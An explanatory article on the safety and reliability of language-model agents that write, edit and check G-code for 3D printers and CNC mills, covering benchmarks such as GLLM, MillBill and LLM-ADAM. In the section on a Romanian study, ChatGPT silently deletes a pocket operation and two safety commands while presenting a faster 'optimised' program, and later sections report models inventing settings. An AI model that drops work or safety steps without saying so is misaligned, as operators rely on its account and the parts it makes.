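# Safety and reliability of language-model agents that run 3D printers and CNC machines

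## What does a language model do when it runs a printer or a machine tool?

3D printers and CNC (computer numerical control) machine tools make solid parts by following a computer program. A printer builds the part in layers, while a CNC machine cuts it from a solid block or bar. For decades conventional software has written most of these programs, and a person has checked them, loaded the material and pressed start. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now suggest settings, explain alarms and write machine programs. In some laboratory systems they also send commands to a machine while it is running. An error in a machine program can snap a tool, ruin a part or injure someone standing nearby.

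### The machines

Filament printing is the most common kind of 3D printing. A motor pushes a strand of plastic, the filament, through a hot nozzle, which draws one thin slice of the part on a flat plate called the bed. The nozzle then rises a fraction of a millimetre and draws the next slice, which fuses to the one below. Prints often fail even when no AI is involved. *LLM-3D Print* (Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani, 2024) cites studies in which 20% of prints in PLA, a common printing plastic, failed, and overall failure rates reached 41.1%, with human error causing about a quarter of the failures. Parts can warp, layers can shift sideways, and the nozzle can release too much or too little plastic or leave fine hairs of it across gaps.

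A powder printer spreads a thin layer of powder over a platform and fuses the grains, usually with a laser, wherever the part should be solid. The platform then sinks and the cycle repeats. With polymer powder, often nylon, the loose grains support the part as it grows. Metal printers melt powders such as titanium or aluminium alloy, commonly under nitrogen or argon, because fine metal powder burns.

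In CNC milling, an operator clamps a block of material in place and a spinning cutter carves the shape out of it. A machining centre is a mill that also loads its own cutters from a magazine. In turning, a lathe instead holds the workpiece in a chuck (a set of jaws) and spins it against the tool, according to WorkSafe New Zealand, the country's workplace safety regulator. A desktop filament printer has small motors and exerts fairly little force, whereas a machining centre has enough power to drive a steel cutter into a steel clamp. Much of the difference in risk between the two machines comes from this difference in power.

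### From a 3D model to a moving tool

A part normally starts as a 3D model in a design program. For a printer, software called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers, adds supports under overhangs and writes the result as G-code, a line-by-line language that specifies where to move, how fast, and what to heat or spin. For a machine tool, a programmer uses CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software to choose the cutters, the order of the cuts and the speeds. The software calculates the tool's path, and a program called a post-processor writes it in the machine's dialect of G-code. The file then goes by memory card, USB stick or network to the controller, the machine's computer and firmware, which carry out the G-code by driving the motors, heaters and spindle. Powder printers often use other instruction formats, so most of what follows about G-code concerns filament printers, mills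 and lathes.

The dialects of G-code differ considerably. In *Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing*, Rossel, Mladenov and colleagues collected 593 documented printer commands and then examined 10,464 real printer files. The files contained 344 different commands, 118 of which were not in the documentation. Even a documented command can vary between firmware families. G29, for example, does basic bed levelling on one and starts a more elaborate multi-point routine on another.

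Slicers and CAM packages already automate most of this. Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert (2025), in *GLLM*, argue for using a language model with machine tools because CAM software is expensive, slow to set up and hard for beginners, while writing G-code by hand is laborious and error-prone. They also note that G-code does not represent geometry, which matters for safety. A file holds positions, speeds and switches, but normally no description of the finished part, the block of metal or the clamps that hold it, so a line that sends the cutter through a clamp can be valid G-code.

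### G-code in twelve lines

LinuxCNC, an open-source project whose software runs mills and lathes, describes a line of G-code as a series of "words", each a letter followed by a number. X and Y give the horizontal position and Z the height. The six lines below cut a straight slot 50 mm long and 1 mm deep on a mill whose operator has set Z0 at the top of the metal.

```
G21 G90 G94
S3000 M3
G0 X10 Y10 Z5
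G1 Z-1 F100
X60 F300
G0 Z5
```

Line 1 selects millimetres (G21; G20 selects inches), positions measured from a fixed zero point (G90), and feed rates per minute (G94). Line 2 starts the spindle clockwise at 3,000 turns a minute. Line 3 is a rapid move (G0, often written G00), which takes the tool to its destination at the highest speed the machine allows. Rapid moves are meant for travel through air, and this one ends 5 mm above the metal. Line 4 is a cutting move (G1 or G01), which takes the tool in a straight line at the feed rate, the speed set by the F word. Here the tool sinks 1 mm into the metal at 100 mm a minute.

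Line 5 has no G word, but the machine still cuts the slot because G1 is modal, meaning it stays in force until another motion command replaces it. Units, distance mode, feed rate, and spindle and coolant settings persist in the same way. Line 6 lifts the tool clear.

Modal state makes G-code compact, but it also means that nobody can tell what a line does from that line alone. If line 1 were missing and the previous job had left the mill in inches, "Z-1" would mean 25.4 mm below the surface and "F100" would mean 2,540 mm a minute, so the cutter would plunge about 25 times too deep and 25 times too fast. The LinuxCNC documentation calls the unit setting perhaps the most critical one, and recommends opening every program with a line that sets each mode explicitly. One permitted way of ending a file leaves the spindle and coolant as they were, so the next program "could start in a dangerous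 condition".

A single wrong character could also damage the workpiece, the tool or the machine. With G0 in place of G1 on line 4, the mill would drive the tool into solid metal at full speed. Abdelaal and colleagues' software checks for rapid moves during a cut for this reason. The controller catches some mistakes itself. LinuxCNC, for example, reports an error if a program commands a cutting move before setting a feed rate, but not if the feed rate is far too high for the metal.

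A filament printer uses the same grammar with a few additions. These lines draw two sides of a 50 mm square in the first layer of a print:

```
G90
M109 S205
G92 E0
G0 X20 Y20 Z0.2 F3000
G1 X70 E1.7 F1200
G1 Y70 E3.4
```

Line 1 again tells the machine to measure positions from a fixed zero. Line 2 heats the nozzle to 205 °C and waits until it reaches that temperature. Line 3 sets the filament counter, E, to zero, and line 4 moves the nozzle to its starting point, 0.2 mm above the bed. Line 5 moves the nozzle 50 mm along X while the motor feeds in 1.7 mm of filament, which is enough because the filament is much thicker than the printed line. Line 6 draws the second side at the same speed because F1200 still applies.

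G0 is much less of a concern on a printer than on a mill. According to Snapmaker's *G0 / G1*, a printer manufacturer's reference page, most printers treat the two commands as the same, and programs use G0 for moves that don't extrude plastic only by convention. The main concerns on a printer are temperature and height, since a Z value below zero can push the nozzle into the bed. Snapmaker's *M109* warns that while the printer waits to reach its target temperature, this heating command can block new instructions from a connected computer, including a remote shutdown, unless a particular emergency option is enabled in the firmware. Software that detects a fault during heating may therefore be unable to act on it.

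### What the language model adds

A language model produces text, so it can control a motor or a heater only through ordinary software. It usually does this with a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request, such as "read nozzle temperature" or "set fan speed to 60%", and a conventional program carries it out and returns the result as text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call.

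The program between the model and the machine is a convenient place to set limits, because every request passes through it. A designer can give it an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted commands, and have it refuse all others. It can also check that each number falls within an operating range, the lowest to highest values suitable for a given machine and material. For PLA, this check would accept a nozzle temperature of 205 °C but reject 2,050 °C.

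Some of the numbers a model uses come from the user. Others come through retrieval, in which software fetches manuals, database records or live readings and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Abdelaal and colleagues' system searches PDFs that define the G-code commands and describe the target machine, then adds the relevant passages to the request. Live readings come from telemetry, the stream of data a machine sends about its state, such as temperature, position, spindle load and alarms.

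The remaining numbers come from the model's training. A language model can output a setting, a coordinate or a sensor reading that has no source. Researchers call this hallucination; a plainer name is "invented value". An invented value can happen to be right. "Spindle load 40%" looks the same on the screen whether a sensor measured it or the model invented it, so the person or program that receives the number needs another way to check where it came from.

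### Four levels of involvement

How much an error matters depends on what lies between the model's text and the machine. There are roughly four arrangements.

In the mildest case, the model only advises. An operator asks which feed rate suits stainless steel, reads the answer and decides whether to type it in. The safeguard is the operator's judgement, which is weaker in beginners, who most need to ask, than in experienced machinists.

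In a role somewhat closer to the machine, the model reads telemetry and reports on it, for example by explaining an alarm or summarising a night's production. If the connection is read-only, the model cannot send commands through it and so cannot use it to cause a wrong movement. Its reports can still be wrong, and someone may leave a failing machine running because the model reported it as healthy.

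The model may also write a program for the machine to run later. In GLLM, a system by Abdelaal and colleagues, a user describes a cut in plain language and a small language model drafts the G-code. The delay between the draft and the first cut helps protect the machine, but only if somebody uses it to check the program. Software can check the code, a simulator can draw the tool's path, and a person can run the job slowly with a hand near the stop button. WorkSafe New Zealand already requires slow running when an operator tries a new program with the machine's door open, whoever wrote the program.

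In live control, the agent sends commands while the machine runs, with no delay for a person to review each one. The printing system of Jadhav and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, photographs a print after each layer and can change the settings before the next. The protection therefore has to be in place beforehand. It consists of the allowlist and range checks in the software that executes the tool calls, the controller's own limits on travel and temperature, and interlocks. An interlock is a device or fixed program that blocks a dangerous action regardless of what requests it, such as a switch that prevents a machine tool from running while its door is open. Each interlock covers only the danger its designer had in mind, so the door switch does not stop a cutter from hitting a clamp while the door is closed.

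A workshop can easily cross from one level to another by accident. If a model writes programs and software starts them automatically, the model effectively has live control of the machine. An operator who types in every suggestion without reading it gives the model nearly the same control.

### What can physically go wrong

None of the accidents below involved a language model, but they show the harm these machines can do to people when something goes wrong, such as a wrong command.

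The most serious danger at a machine tool is flying metal. Oregon OSHA's *CNC Lathe Safety* (2020), a hazard alert from the state's workplace safety agency, describes the death of a machinist who was turning a 40-pound pump rotor. The rotor was a different size from the ones he had worked on before, and the chuck jaws did not hold it properly. It came loose, broke through the plastic viewing window and hit him in the chest, throwing him 27 feet. The cause was the clamping, which a G-code file does not describe, and an agent would not know about it unless a sensor or a person reported it. The program still affects how severe such an accident is, because the energy in a spinning part grows with the square of its speed. Doubling the spindle speed quadruples the energy of anything that comes loose.

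A cutting tool can also leave its holder at speed and pierce the window or even the steel guard, according to WorkSafe New Zealand, and cutting fluids weaken polycarbonate windows by about 10% a year. That guidance predates the country's current safety law, but the physical hazards are the same. More ordinary injuries come from hot surfaces and from moving parts that catch fingers, hair or clothing.

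Fire is a particular hazard of printers. The powder used in metal printing can burn or explode. OSHA (2014), the US federal workplace safety agency, cited a Massachusetts printing firm that worked with titanium and aluminium alloy powders after an explosion and fire in November 2013 left an employee with third-degree burns. Filament printers can also catch fire because of electrical faults. CPSC's *Bambu Lab Recalls A1 3D Printers* (2024), a notice from the US consumer product regulator, covers about 12,800 machines whose heated-bed cable could short-circuit and spark if it was bent or damaged, even if the G-code was correct.

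Fumes and dust harm people slowly. *Safe 3D Printing is for Everyone, Everywhere*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace health research, lists organic vapours and ultrafine particles (smaller than 100 nanometres) among the hazards of printing. The Texas Department of Insurance links such emissions to headaches and irritated airways, and also warns that the nitrogen or argon used in some printers can cause suffocation. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that NIOSH found metal on the skin and clothing of employees at a metal-printing plant who did not handle powder, although exposures stayed below legal or recommended limits.

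Damage to the machine itself comes mostly from collisions, as when a mill runs its tool or spindle into a vice, or a printer grinds its nozzle into the bed or the half-finished print. Overheating is the other well-known cause, though Rossel and colleagues note that many printers have protection against it and against moves beyond the end of an axis. They study deliberate sabotage, and class 278 of the 593 documented commands as potentially harmful if used by an attacker, including some that only leak information. The list is also relevant to accidental errors, because a motor or heater responds the same way to a harmful number whether an attacker chose it or a language model made it up.

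Most errors will only ruin a part and waste some hours and material. A defective part that looks fine is more dangerous. Rossel and colleagues explain that changes to printer G-code can weaken a part by leaving gaps inside it, stopping its layers from bonding or altering the angle at which it prints. Even weighing the part will not reveal the fault if the plastic missing from one place has been added in another. The part may then injure someone who relies on it later, such as a patient with a printed medical device or a passenger in an aircraft. Door switches and emergency stops in the workshop cannot protect that person, so someone has to inspect or test the part before it leaves.

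## Can a language model write a correct machine program?

A language model can write a correct program for a simple part. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could already write a milling program that made the right part in simulation. The strongest models of late 2026 still get some of the surface wrong on complicated parts. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. In the one study below that cut metal, a person first had to repair the program.

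### Early tests on printer files

In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 for the G-code of a shape they had described in words. Printer files are long, and GPT-4 could not produce a complete one. The researchers then had it write the shape as a triangle mesh, which an ordinary slicer successfully converted to G-code.

Jignasu, Marshall and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for G-Code Debugging, Manipulation, and Comprehension*, tested whether five models from late 2023 could repair and edit existing G-code files for 3D printers. They changed a single G1 in a 204-line file to G13, an invalid command. GPT-4 found the error at once, Claude-2 needed a hint that the command was invalid, and GPT-3.5 failed. Two open models, Llama-2-70b and Starcoder, did not recognise the file as G-code. The models also had to shift,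 enlarge, skew and rotate a cube, a cylinder and an S-shape. They did better with single layers than with whole objects, perhaps partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could take only about 500 lines at a time.

The instructions given to every model wrongly defined M109 as the command for bed temperature. M109 normally heats the nozzle, so a model that followed this definition to warm the bed to 60 °C would instead set the nozzle to 60 °C, far too cold to melt plastic.

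Newer models soon did better. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat two Llama 3.1 models at finding faults in G-code on FDM-Bench, a later set of printing tasks. The next section covers *LLM-ADAM* (2026), which uses this ability to screen files before printing.

### A chatbot programs a mill

In *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (2025), Šket, Potočnik and colleagues at the University of Maribor in Slovenia asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to write a program for the kind of job a trainee machinist might get. The part was a 150 mm cube with a hole near each corner of the top face and a central through-hole with a wider recess at its mouth. The program also had to mill 1 mm off the top. The prompt described the part, the tools and the machine, and specified the units, the coordinate system and how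 to allow for tool length. The researchers then simulated the programs in Siemens NX, a commercial CAM package.

GPT-3.5 never produced a fully working program, though it could manage jobs that involved only drilling. Its best attempt left part of the top face uncut, followed an arc in the wrong direction, milled the central recess off-centre and drove the tool into the workpiece. GPT-4o's program made the part as designed.

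The researchers next planted three errors in a correct program. They removed M3, the command that starts the spindle, replaced a cutting move with a rapid one, and raised a spindle speed from 7,160 to 716,000 revolutions per minute. GPT-3.5 found no errors. GPT-4o corrected all three and explained why each was a problem.

This is a small test, with one part and three errors. The part has only flat faces and round holes, and Šket and colleagues did not try curved surfaces or any particular controller's dialect. They recommend expert supervision even for simple jobs.

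GPT-4.1 did similarly well at checking lathe programs. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) tested it on 16 short programs, each with a screenshot of the lathe's control panel. Half the programs contained an error, such as two conflicting motion commands on one line or an unsafe feed rate. GPT-4.1 judged 14 or 15 of the 16 correctly, depending on the prompt, but it was much worse at reading from the screenshot whether the workpiece was clamped.

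### The strongest models on harder parts

The most demanding of these tests is *MillBill* (2026), which covers 100 parts from a public library, in materials from plastic to titanium. The machine has to cut 90 of them from more than one side, so an operator must turn the part and clamp it again. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received the 3D model, the starting block, a tool library and the machine's limits. They could also write and run Python code to calculate the tool's path. The researchers simulated the resulting programs and measured how much of each part's surface came within 0.1 mm of the design.

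GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.3% and Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0%, but scores varied widely between parts. On one part, Opus 5.5 scored 48.2% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Many of the errors occurred when the part lay on its side, because the agent had to convert every coordinate to the new orientation and sometimes got it wrong. Other programs had wrong tool offsets, or cut into the finished part during an added pass meant to remove sharp edges. A second pass can remove leftover metal but can't repair gouges, where the tool has cut away metal that should have stayed. Gouges covered 1.5% of the surface with GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% with Opus 5.5.

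The paper also introduces MillBill, a system in which a language model chooses the operations and tools while conventional software calculates the coordinates. With Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, the system scored 97.4%. When the same model had to write the G-code itself, it produced usable programs for only 82 parts and scored 7.9% on them. Leaving those blocks uncut would have scored 10.6%, since some faces of a block already match the part. The conventional software scored 97.0% without any language model, so the language model added less than half a percentage point.

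The comparison somewhat understates what the frontier models can do. Each agent had a budget of $2 per part and never saw how its programs performed in the simulator, whereas MillBill could revise its plan up to twice. Even so, at a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of MillBill, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

In other respects, the scores are too high for every system. The simulation leaves out clamps, vibration and tool bending, and six of the parts are too long for a typical machine. The simulation also lets a rapid move remove metal as cleanly as a cutting move. A program could therefore score well while driving the tool at full speed through metal that needed to be removed, which could break the tool on a real mill. MillBill has a separate check for rapid moves below the top of the block, but the surface score does not include it.

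Conventional software also makes mistakes. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) points out that slicers have bugs and sometimes write G-code that does not match the model. MillBill has to rewrite some of the hole-making cycles produced by FreeCAD, an open-source design and machining package, because they are unsafe in their generic form.

Another 2026 study, *Comprehensive analysis of large language model capabilities in face milling operations*, checked models' work on a single type of cut, again using a simulated machine. None of these studies ran a program written by a 2026 model on a real machine.

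### How GLLM checks its own programs

Errors in a draft matter less if software catches them before the machine starts. Abdelaal and colleagues built GLLM around this idea. Its main model is StarCoder-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, which they trained further on G-code and other code from public repositories. The system works as follows:

1. The model reads the user's description and extracts the material, shape, dimensions, starting point, tool path, depth, feed rate and spindle speed.
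2. Ordinary software compares this list with a template and asks the user for anything missing, which leaves the model less reason to invent values. It then draws the path in two dimensions for the user to confirm. If a job involves several shapes, GLLM splits it up and handles each one separately.
3. Retrieval adds passages from the G-code and machine manuals to the prompt.
4. The model drafts the program.
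5. A series of checks looks for errors. If one fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again, until the program passes or reaches a fixed number of attempts.
6. The user can open the finished program in CAMotics, an open-source simulator.

The first checks are simple. One compares every command with a list of known commands, so it would reject "G022" as a misspelling of G02. Another flags any lines after M30, which ends the program, because the machine would never reach them. Others detect rapid moves during a cut and sideways moves while a drill is below a safe height.

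The last check compares the path in the program with the path the user confirmed, using a measure called the Hausdorff distance. For each point on one path, the software finds the nearest point on the other and notes how far away it is. It does this in both directions and takes the largest distance it finds. For two sets of points A and B:

```
H(A, B) = the larger of:
    the greatest distance from any point in A to its nearest point in B
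    the greatest distance from any point in B to its nearest point in A
```

Suppose a user wants a square with corners at (0, 0), (50, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50), in millimetres, and the program puts the third corner at (50, 47) but the other three in the right place. The misplaced corner is 3 mm from the nearest corner of the plan, and the planned corner at (50, 50) is 3 mm from the nearest corner in the program, so the Hausdorff distance is 3 mm. With a tolerance of 0.5 mm, the program would fail and the model would have to try again.

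Measuring in both directions matters when the program leaves something out. If the program skipped the fourth corner, every point in it would still match the plan. But the missing corner would be 50 mm from the nearest point in the program, so the overall distance would be 50 mm.

This check can miss large errors. The published algorithm reads only the X and Y coordinates, so a slot 20 mm deep instead of 2 mm would still get a distance of zero. It also appears to ignore the order of the points. If so, a tool that visited the four corners of the square in the wrong order could cut both diagonals through the part and still pass. The plan is not independent evidence, because the model extracted it from the user's description. If the model misread the description, only a user who looks closely at the drawing will notice.

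Abdelaal and colleagues tested GLLM with four models on six tasks, such as milling a hexagon and drilling a grid of holes, and averaged the results over five runs. CodeLlama-7B and the retrained StarCoder-3B succeeded about 80% of the time when they worked from the user's raw description, and 100% of the time when they worked from the structured list of parameters from steps 1 and 2. Adding retrieval to the raw descriptions made all four models perform worse, which Abdelaal and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain.

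"Success" here means that a program passed GLLM's own checks. Nobody cut a part with it. The checks don't cover clamps, how far the tool sticks out of its holder, or the force on the cutter, so a program that passes could still cut into a clamp or snap a thin tool. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) proposes adding a formal proof of safety to this kind of system, an approach examined in a later section.

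### ChatGPT edits a working program

*CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), from the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania, is the study that did cut metal. The researchers started with a working program for an aluminium car part from SolidCam, a commercial CAM package. They asked ChatGPT, in a version from late 2024 or early 2025, to rewrite the program for better quality and a shorter machining time. On a Haas mill, they made three parts with the original program and three with the rewritten one.

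ChatGPT's program ran in 1 minute 45 seconds instead of 2 minutes 39 seconds, a saving of 34% (the paper gives 37%). But ChatGPT had deleted the operation that milled a pocket, so all three parts were scrap. Skipping the pocket accounted for 45 of the 54 seconds saved, so the genuine improvement was 9 seconds, or about 6%.

ChatGPT had also deleted two kinds of safety command, and it gave no warning that anything was missing. G43 makes the controller allow for the length of the tool in the spindle, since a long drill reaches further down than a short cutter. G28 sends the machine back to a safe position. The researchers had to restore G43 before they could run the program, because without it the tool would have broken and ruined the part.

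The surfaces that ChatGPT's program did cut were much smoother, with an average roughness of 0.11 micrometres instead of 0.68. This is hard to explain, because ChatGPT had raised the feed rates as well as the spindle speeds, and faster feeds normally leave a rougher surface, according to the paper. The comparison used only three parts from each program, so the result needs repeating.

The paper suggests that ChatGPT dropped the pocket because its training favours short answers, and the pocket was the longest block in the program, at 31% of the code. Other causes it suggests are a poor grasp of geometry and training examples in which "optimising" means simplifying. One prompt on one part cannot show which explanation is right. The prompt did not specify that every feature had to stay, which an engineer would have taken for granted, and ChatGPT might have kept the pocket if the request had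 been more explicit.

### Five kinds of error

The errors in these studies fall into five groups, which call for different checks.

| Kind of error | Examples | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | G13 instead of G1; a feed command with no number | A syntax checker or the controller |
| Geometry | An arc in the wrong direction; a missing pocket | A simulation that compares the result with the 3D model |
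| Missing safety line | No M3 to start the spindle; no G43 for tool length | A list of required commands |
| Wrong dialect | M109 used to heat the bed | The manual for that machine, or a test on the same controller |
| Unsuitable speed | 716,000 turns a minute; a feed too fast for the metal | Range checks, and cutting data for the tool and material |

Syntax errors are usually the least dangerous, because a controller normally stops when it cannot read a line. Geometry errors are harder to find, since every line may be valid and only the finished shape is wrong. Dialect errors can be worse than syntax errors when two machines accept the same command but do different things with it, as different printers do with G29. Šket and colleagues note that Fanuc, Siemens, Heidenhain and other controllers often need their own version of a program, and that GPT-4o's ability to adapt to them is untested.

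Speeds are deceptive because a number can be normal for the machine and wrong for the tool. Machinists choose a cutting speed, v, which is how fast the edge of the tool should pass through the metal in metres a minute. They then convert it to a spindle speed, n, in turns a minute, using the tool's diameter, D, in millimetres:

```
n = 1000 × v / (π × D)
```

A 10 mm cutter should turn about 3,180 times a minute for its edge to move at 100 metres a minute. If the program keeps that spindle speed after changing to a 50 mm cutter, the edge moves at 500 metres a minute, five times the intended speed. A range check would catch a spindle speed of 716,000 turns a minute, but it would miss this error because 3,180 is well within what most mills can do.

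### When valid code is dangerous

A program can wreck a machine even if every command is valid and the path is right. Suppose a model writes the lines below to cut a recess 2 mm deep in the middle of a metal block 40 mm thick. The operator has set the zero point at the centre of the block's top face.

```
G90 G94
S3000 M3
G0 X0 Y0 Z5
G1 Z-2 F100
G0 Z5
```

The numbers are in millimetres, but the model has left out G21 and the controller is still set to inches, as in the slot example earlier. "Z-2" therefore means 2 × 25.4 = 50.8 mm below the surface. The program sends the tool through the whole block and 10.8 mm into whatever is underneath, perhaps the vice or the machine's table. The feed is also 25.4 times too fast, so the tool would travel the 50.8 mm in 1.2 seconds if it did not break first. A careful operator would get one warning, because the rapid move on line 3 would stop 127 mm above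 the block instead of 5 mm.

Software could easily miss the error. Each command is valid, and GLLM's path check would find no difference between this program and the plan. A range check on the numbers alone would accept a feed of 100. A simulator that starts in millimetres would show a correct 2 mm recess, because it would not have the unit setting left over on the real machine.

None of these studies measured how often models make this mistake. Šket and colleagues specified the units in their prompt, and *MillBill* told its agents to use G21. People also confuse units. Šket and colleagues' tool table gives a cutting speed of 100 millimetres a minute, but they presumably meant metres, because at the listed speed their 50 mm cutter would turn less than once a minute.

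The simplest defence is to reject any program that does not set its units before the first move. This would catch the missing G21 above, but not a program that selects inches and then gives its dimensions in millimetres. To catch that error, the software also needs the units used in the drawing.

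## Where do invented settings come from, and do manuals cure them?

A program can have the right units and path and still fail because the model made up a setting. Giving the model the relevant manual corrects many of these errors when the manual contains the value. It does not help if the manual is missing or the operator has loaded a different material. The best system tested for checking printer files against manuals also rejects roughly half of the good files.

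### Why a model guesses

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Many of those documents mention PLA alongside a nozzle temperature of about 200 °C, so a model asked about PLA will usually give a number near that, which is usually fine. For a rare material or an unusual tool, the collection may contain the right value only once or not at all. The model still answers with a number and a unit, because it doesn't look anything up.

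In *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 for the diameter of a number 82 drill. In the US system of numbered drills, higher numbers mean thinner drills, and number 82 measures 0.0125 inches, or about 0.3 mm. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 0.082 inches and attributed the figure to a formula. GPT-4o-mini answered 0.413 inches, which is 33 times the correct diameter. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly stated that number 80 measures 0.0135 inches and that drills get thinner as the numbers rise, but gave 0.0156 inches for number 82, which would make it thicker than number 80.

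GPT-4o's answer for number 82, 0.0120 inches, was close. When asked about number 84, it replied that the standard series stops at 80 and that the question might contain a typing error. The paper counts this as a wrong answer because its drill chart lists number 84. In a workshop, this mistake would be much safer than answering 0.413 inches, because it would prompt the operator to check.

Current models know more, but some still guess often. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes a test that asks each model 3,000 factual questions without tools and scores correct answers separately from the tendency to guess. In the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%,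 both at maximum effort.

These percentages exclude the questions a model answers correctly. If a model with Astra's rate answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30 and respond "I don't know" to about 12.

OpenAI has already reduced the rate substantially, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, so the rise from 51% to 59% does not show that OpenAI's newest model guesses more than the one before it.

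The questions cover a broad range of topics but not machining, and a model might guess more or less often about feed rates than about history. An agent in a workshop would also normally have some documents to search. Still, the figures show that a buyer cannot assume a stronger model will report when it lacks a value.

### Why there is rarely one right value

Even a well-informed model cannot give the right setting if the question leaves out relevant facts. Eslaminia, Jackson and colleagues (2024) note in *FDM-Bench* that the best settings for a filament printer depend on the machine, the filament and the nozzle size, and that the settings affect one another. A nozzle temperature that works with the cooling fan at half power may cause a defect when the fan runs at full power.

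The same is true of metal. Hoang and colleagues also asked their seven models how fast to drill 4140, a common alloy steel. American machinists measure cutting speed in surface feet per minute (SFM). Llama 3.1 8B suggested 50 to 300 SFM, depending on the drill and the finish required, which is about 490 to 2,900 rpm for a 10 mm drill. GPT-4o suggested 70 to 100 SFM for annealed (soft) steel and a high-speed steel drill. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite suggested 40 to 60 SFM for hardened steel.

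The paper gives 90 SFM as the reference answer and treats the ranges as vague. But the question didn't specify the steel's hardness or the drill's material. A carbide drill can run much faster than a high-speed steel one, and hardened steel needs a slower speed than soft steel. GPT-4o's answer included the reference value and listed the conditions under which it applied, which is arguably more useful to a machinist than the single number.

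### How LLM-ADAM compares a file with the manual

FDM-Bench was an early attempt to measure how well models spot bad settings. Eslaminia and colleagues printed a small bridge in PLA with different settings and gave four models the G-code for 16 of the prints. Four of these prints were sound, four had too little plastic, four had too much, and four had turned into "spaghetti", a tangle of filament that forms when a part comes loose or the nozzle knocks it out of place. The researchers caused many of the tangles by printing fast and lowering the bed temperature from the usual 60 °C to 35–40 °C.

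GPT-4o identified 62% of the files correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger of two Llama models scored 44%, and the smaller Llama scored 31%. Random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o and Claude also classified too many files as sound, which is more dangerous in a safety check than classifying too many as faulty.

*LLM-ADAM*, published in May 2026 by a group that includes several of the same researchers, splits the task into subtasks. The system takes a G-code file and the names of the printer and material, then predicts whether the part will be sound or have one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping or stringing. It uses no photographs or sensor readings because it is meant to catch the problem before printing starts.

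A language model called the extractor reads the file and fills in a form with fields such as temperatures, layer height, line width, fan speed, and how far the printer pulls the filament back between moves. If the file does not contain a value, the extractor should leave the field empty, which gives it an alternative to making one up. Ordinary software then converts the values to standard units.

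The reference model uses the manuals for that printer and material to fill in a matching form with the lowest and highest recommended values for each setting. This step only has to run once for each combination of printer and material. In the researchers' early tests, the ranges models gave from memory could differ from those in the manuals.

Ordinary code now compares the two forms. For a setting with value v and a recommended range from l to u, it calculates:

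```
deviation d:
    l − v   if v is below the range
    0       if v is inside the range
    v − u   if v is above the range

relative deviation = d / (u − l)
```

Suppose a file sets the bed to 35 °C and the manual recommends 55 to 65 °C. The deviation is 55 − 35 = 20 degrees and the range is 10 degrees wide, so the relative deviation is 20 / 10 = 2.0. If the nozzle is also 20 degrees too cold but its recommended range is 40 degrees wide, its relative deviation is only 0.5. Dividing by the width puts temperatures, speeds and distances on one scale, which shows which setting is furthest outside its range.

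The code writes these figures into a deviation table and marks each value as too low, too high or in range. The code does the subtraction, so a language model cannot get the arithmetic wrong. But the table has gaps where the manual gives no range for a setting. It also lacks a relative deviation where the manual recommends a single temperature, because the range then has zero width.

Finally, a judge model reads the table, both forms and part of the G-code, and names the most likely outcome. It must cite evidence and give reasons, so an operator can trace a strange verdict back to, for example, a misread temperature.

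### How well it works

To test the system, the researchers printed 200 parts on two desktop printers, a Prusa MK4S and a Bambu Lab P1S, in two plastics, PLA and ABS. They designed 40 parts for each of the five outcomes and inspected every part by eye. They made some files deliberately difficult. For instance, a few sound parts came from files with settings outside the recommended ranges.

The best version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both reference and judge and GPT-5.4-mini as extractor, was right on 87.5% of the files. A single Gemini model with a carefully written prompt was right on 59.5%. The researchers had picked the best version using 40 of the same files, which can inflate a result, but it scored 87.5% on both those 40 and the full set. Accuracy ranged from 80% for PLA on the Prusa to 92% for ABS on the Bambu Lab.

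*LLM-ADAM* attributes the improvement to dividing up the work. The comparison cannot establish this, because the single model received only the G-code, while the full system also had the manuals. Some of the 28-point gap may come from having the right ranges. A fairer test would give the single model the manuals too.

The models also made errors when reading values from the file. In a separate test on 20 files with 18 settings each, the researchers compared the extracted values with ones they had recorded by hand. GPT-5.4-mini was within tolerance on 94.4% of the settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91.1%. Even the best of the three got 20 of the 360 values wrong, an average of one per file. These errors differ from guesses about an unfamiliar drill because the model was given the file. A wrong value then goes into the deviation table, where exact arithmetic makes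 it look trustworthy.

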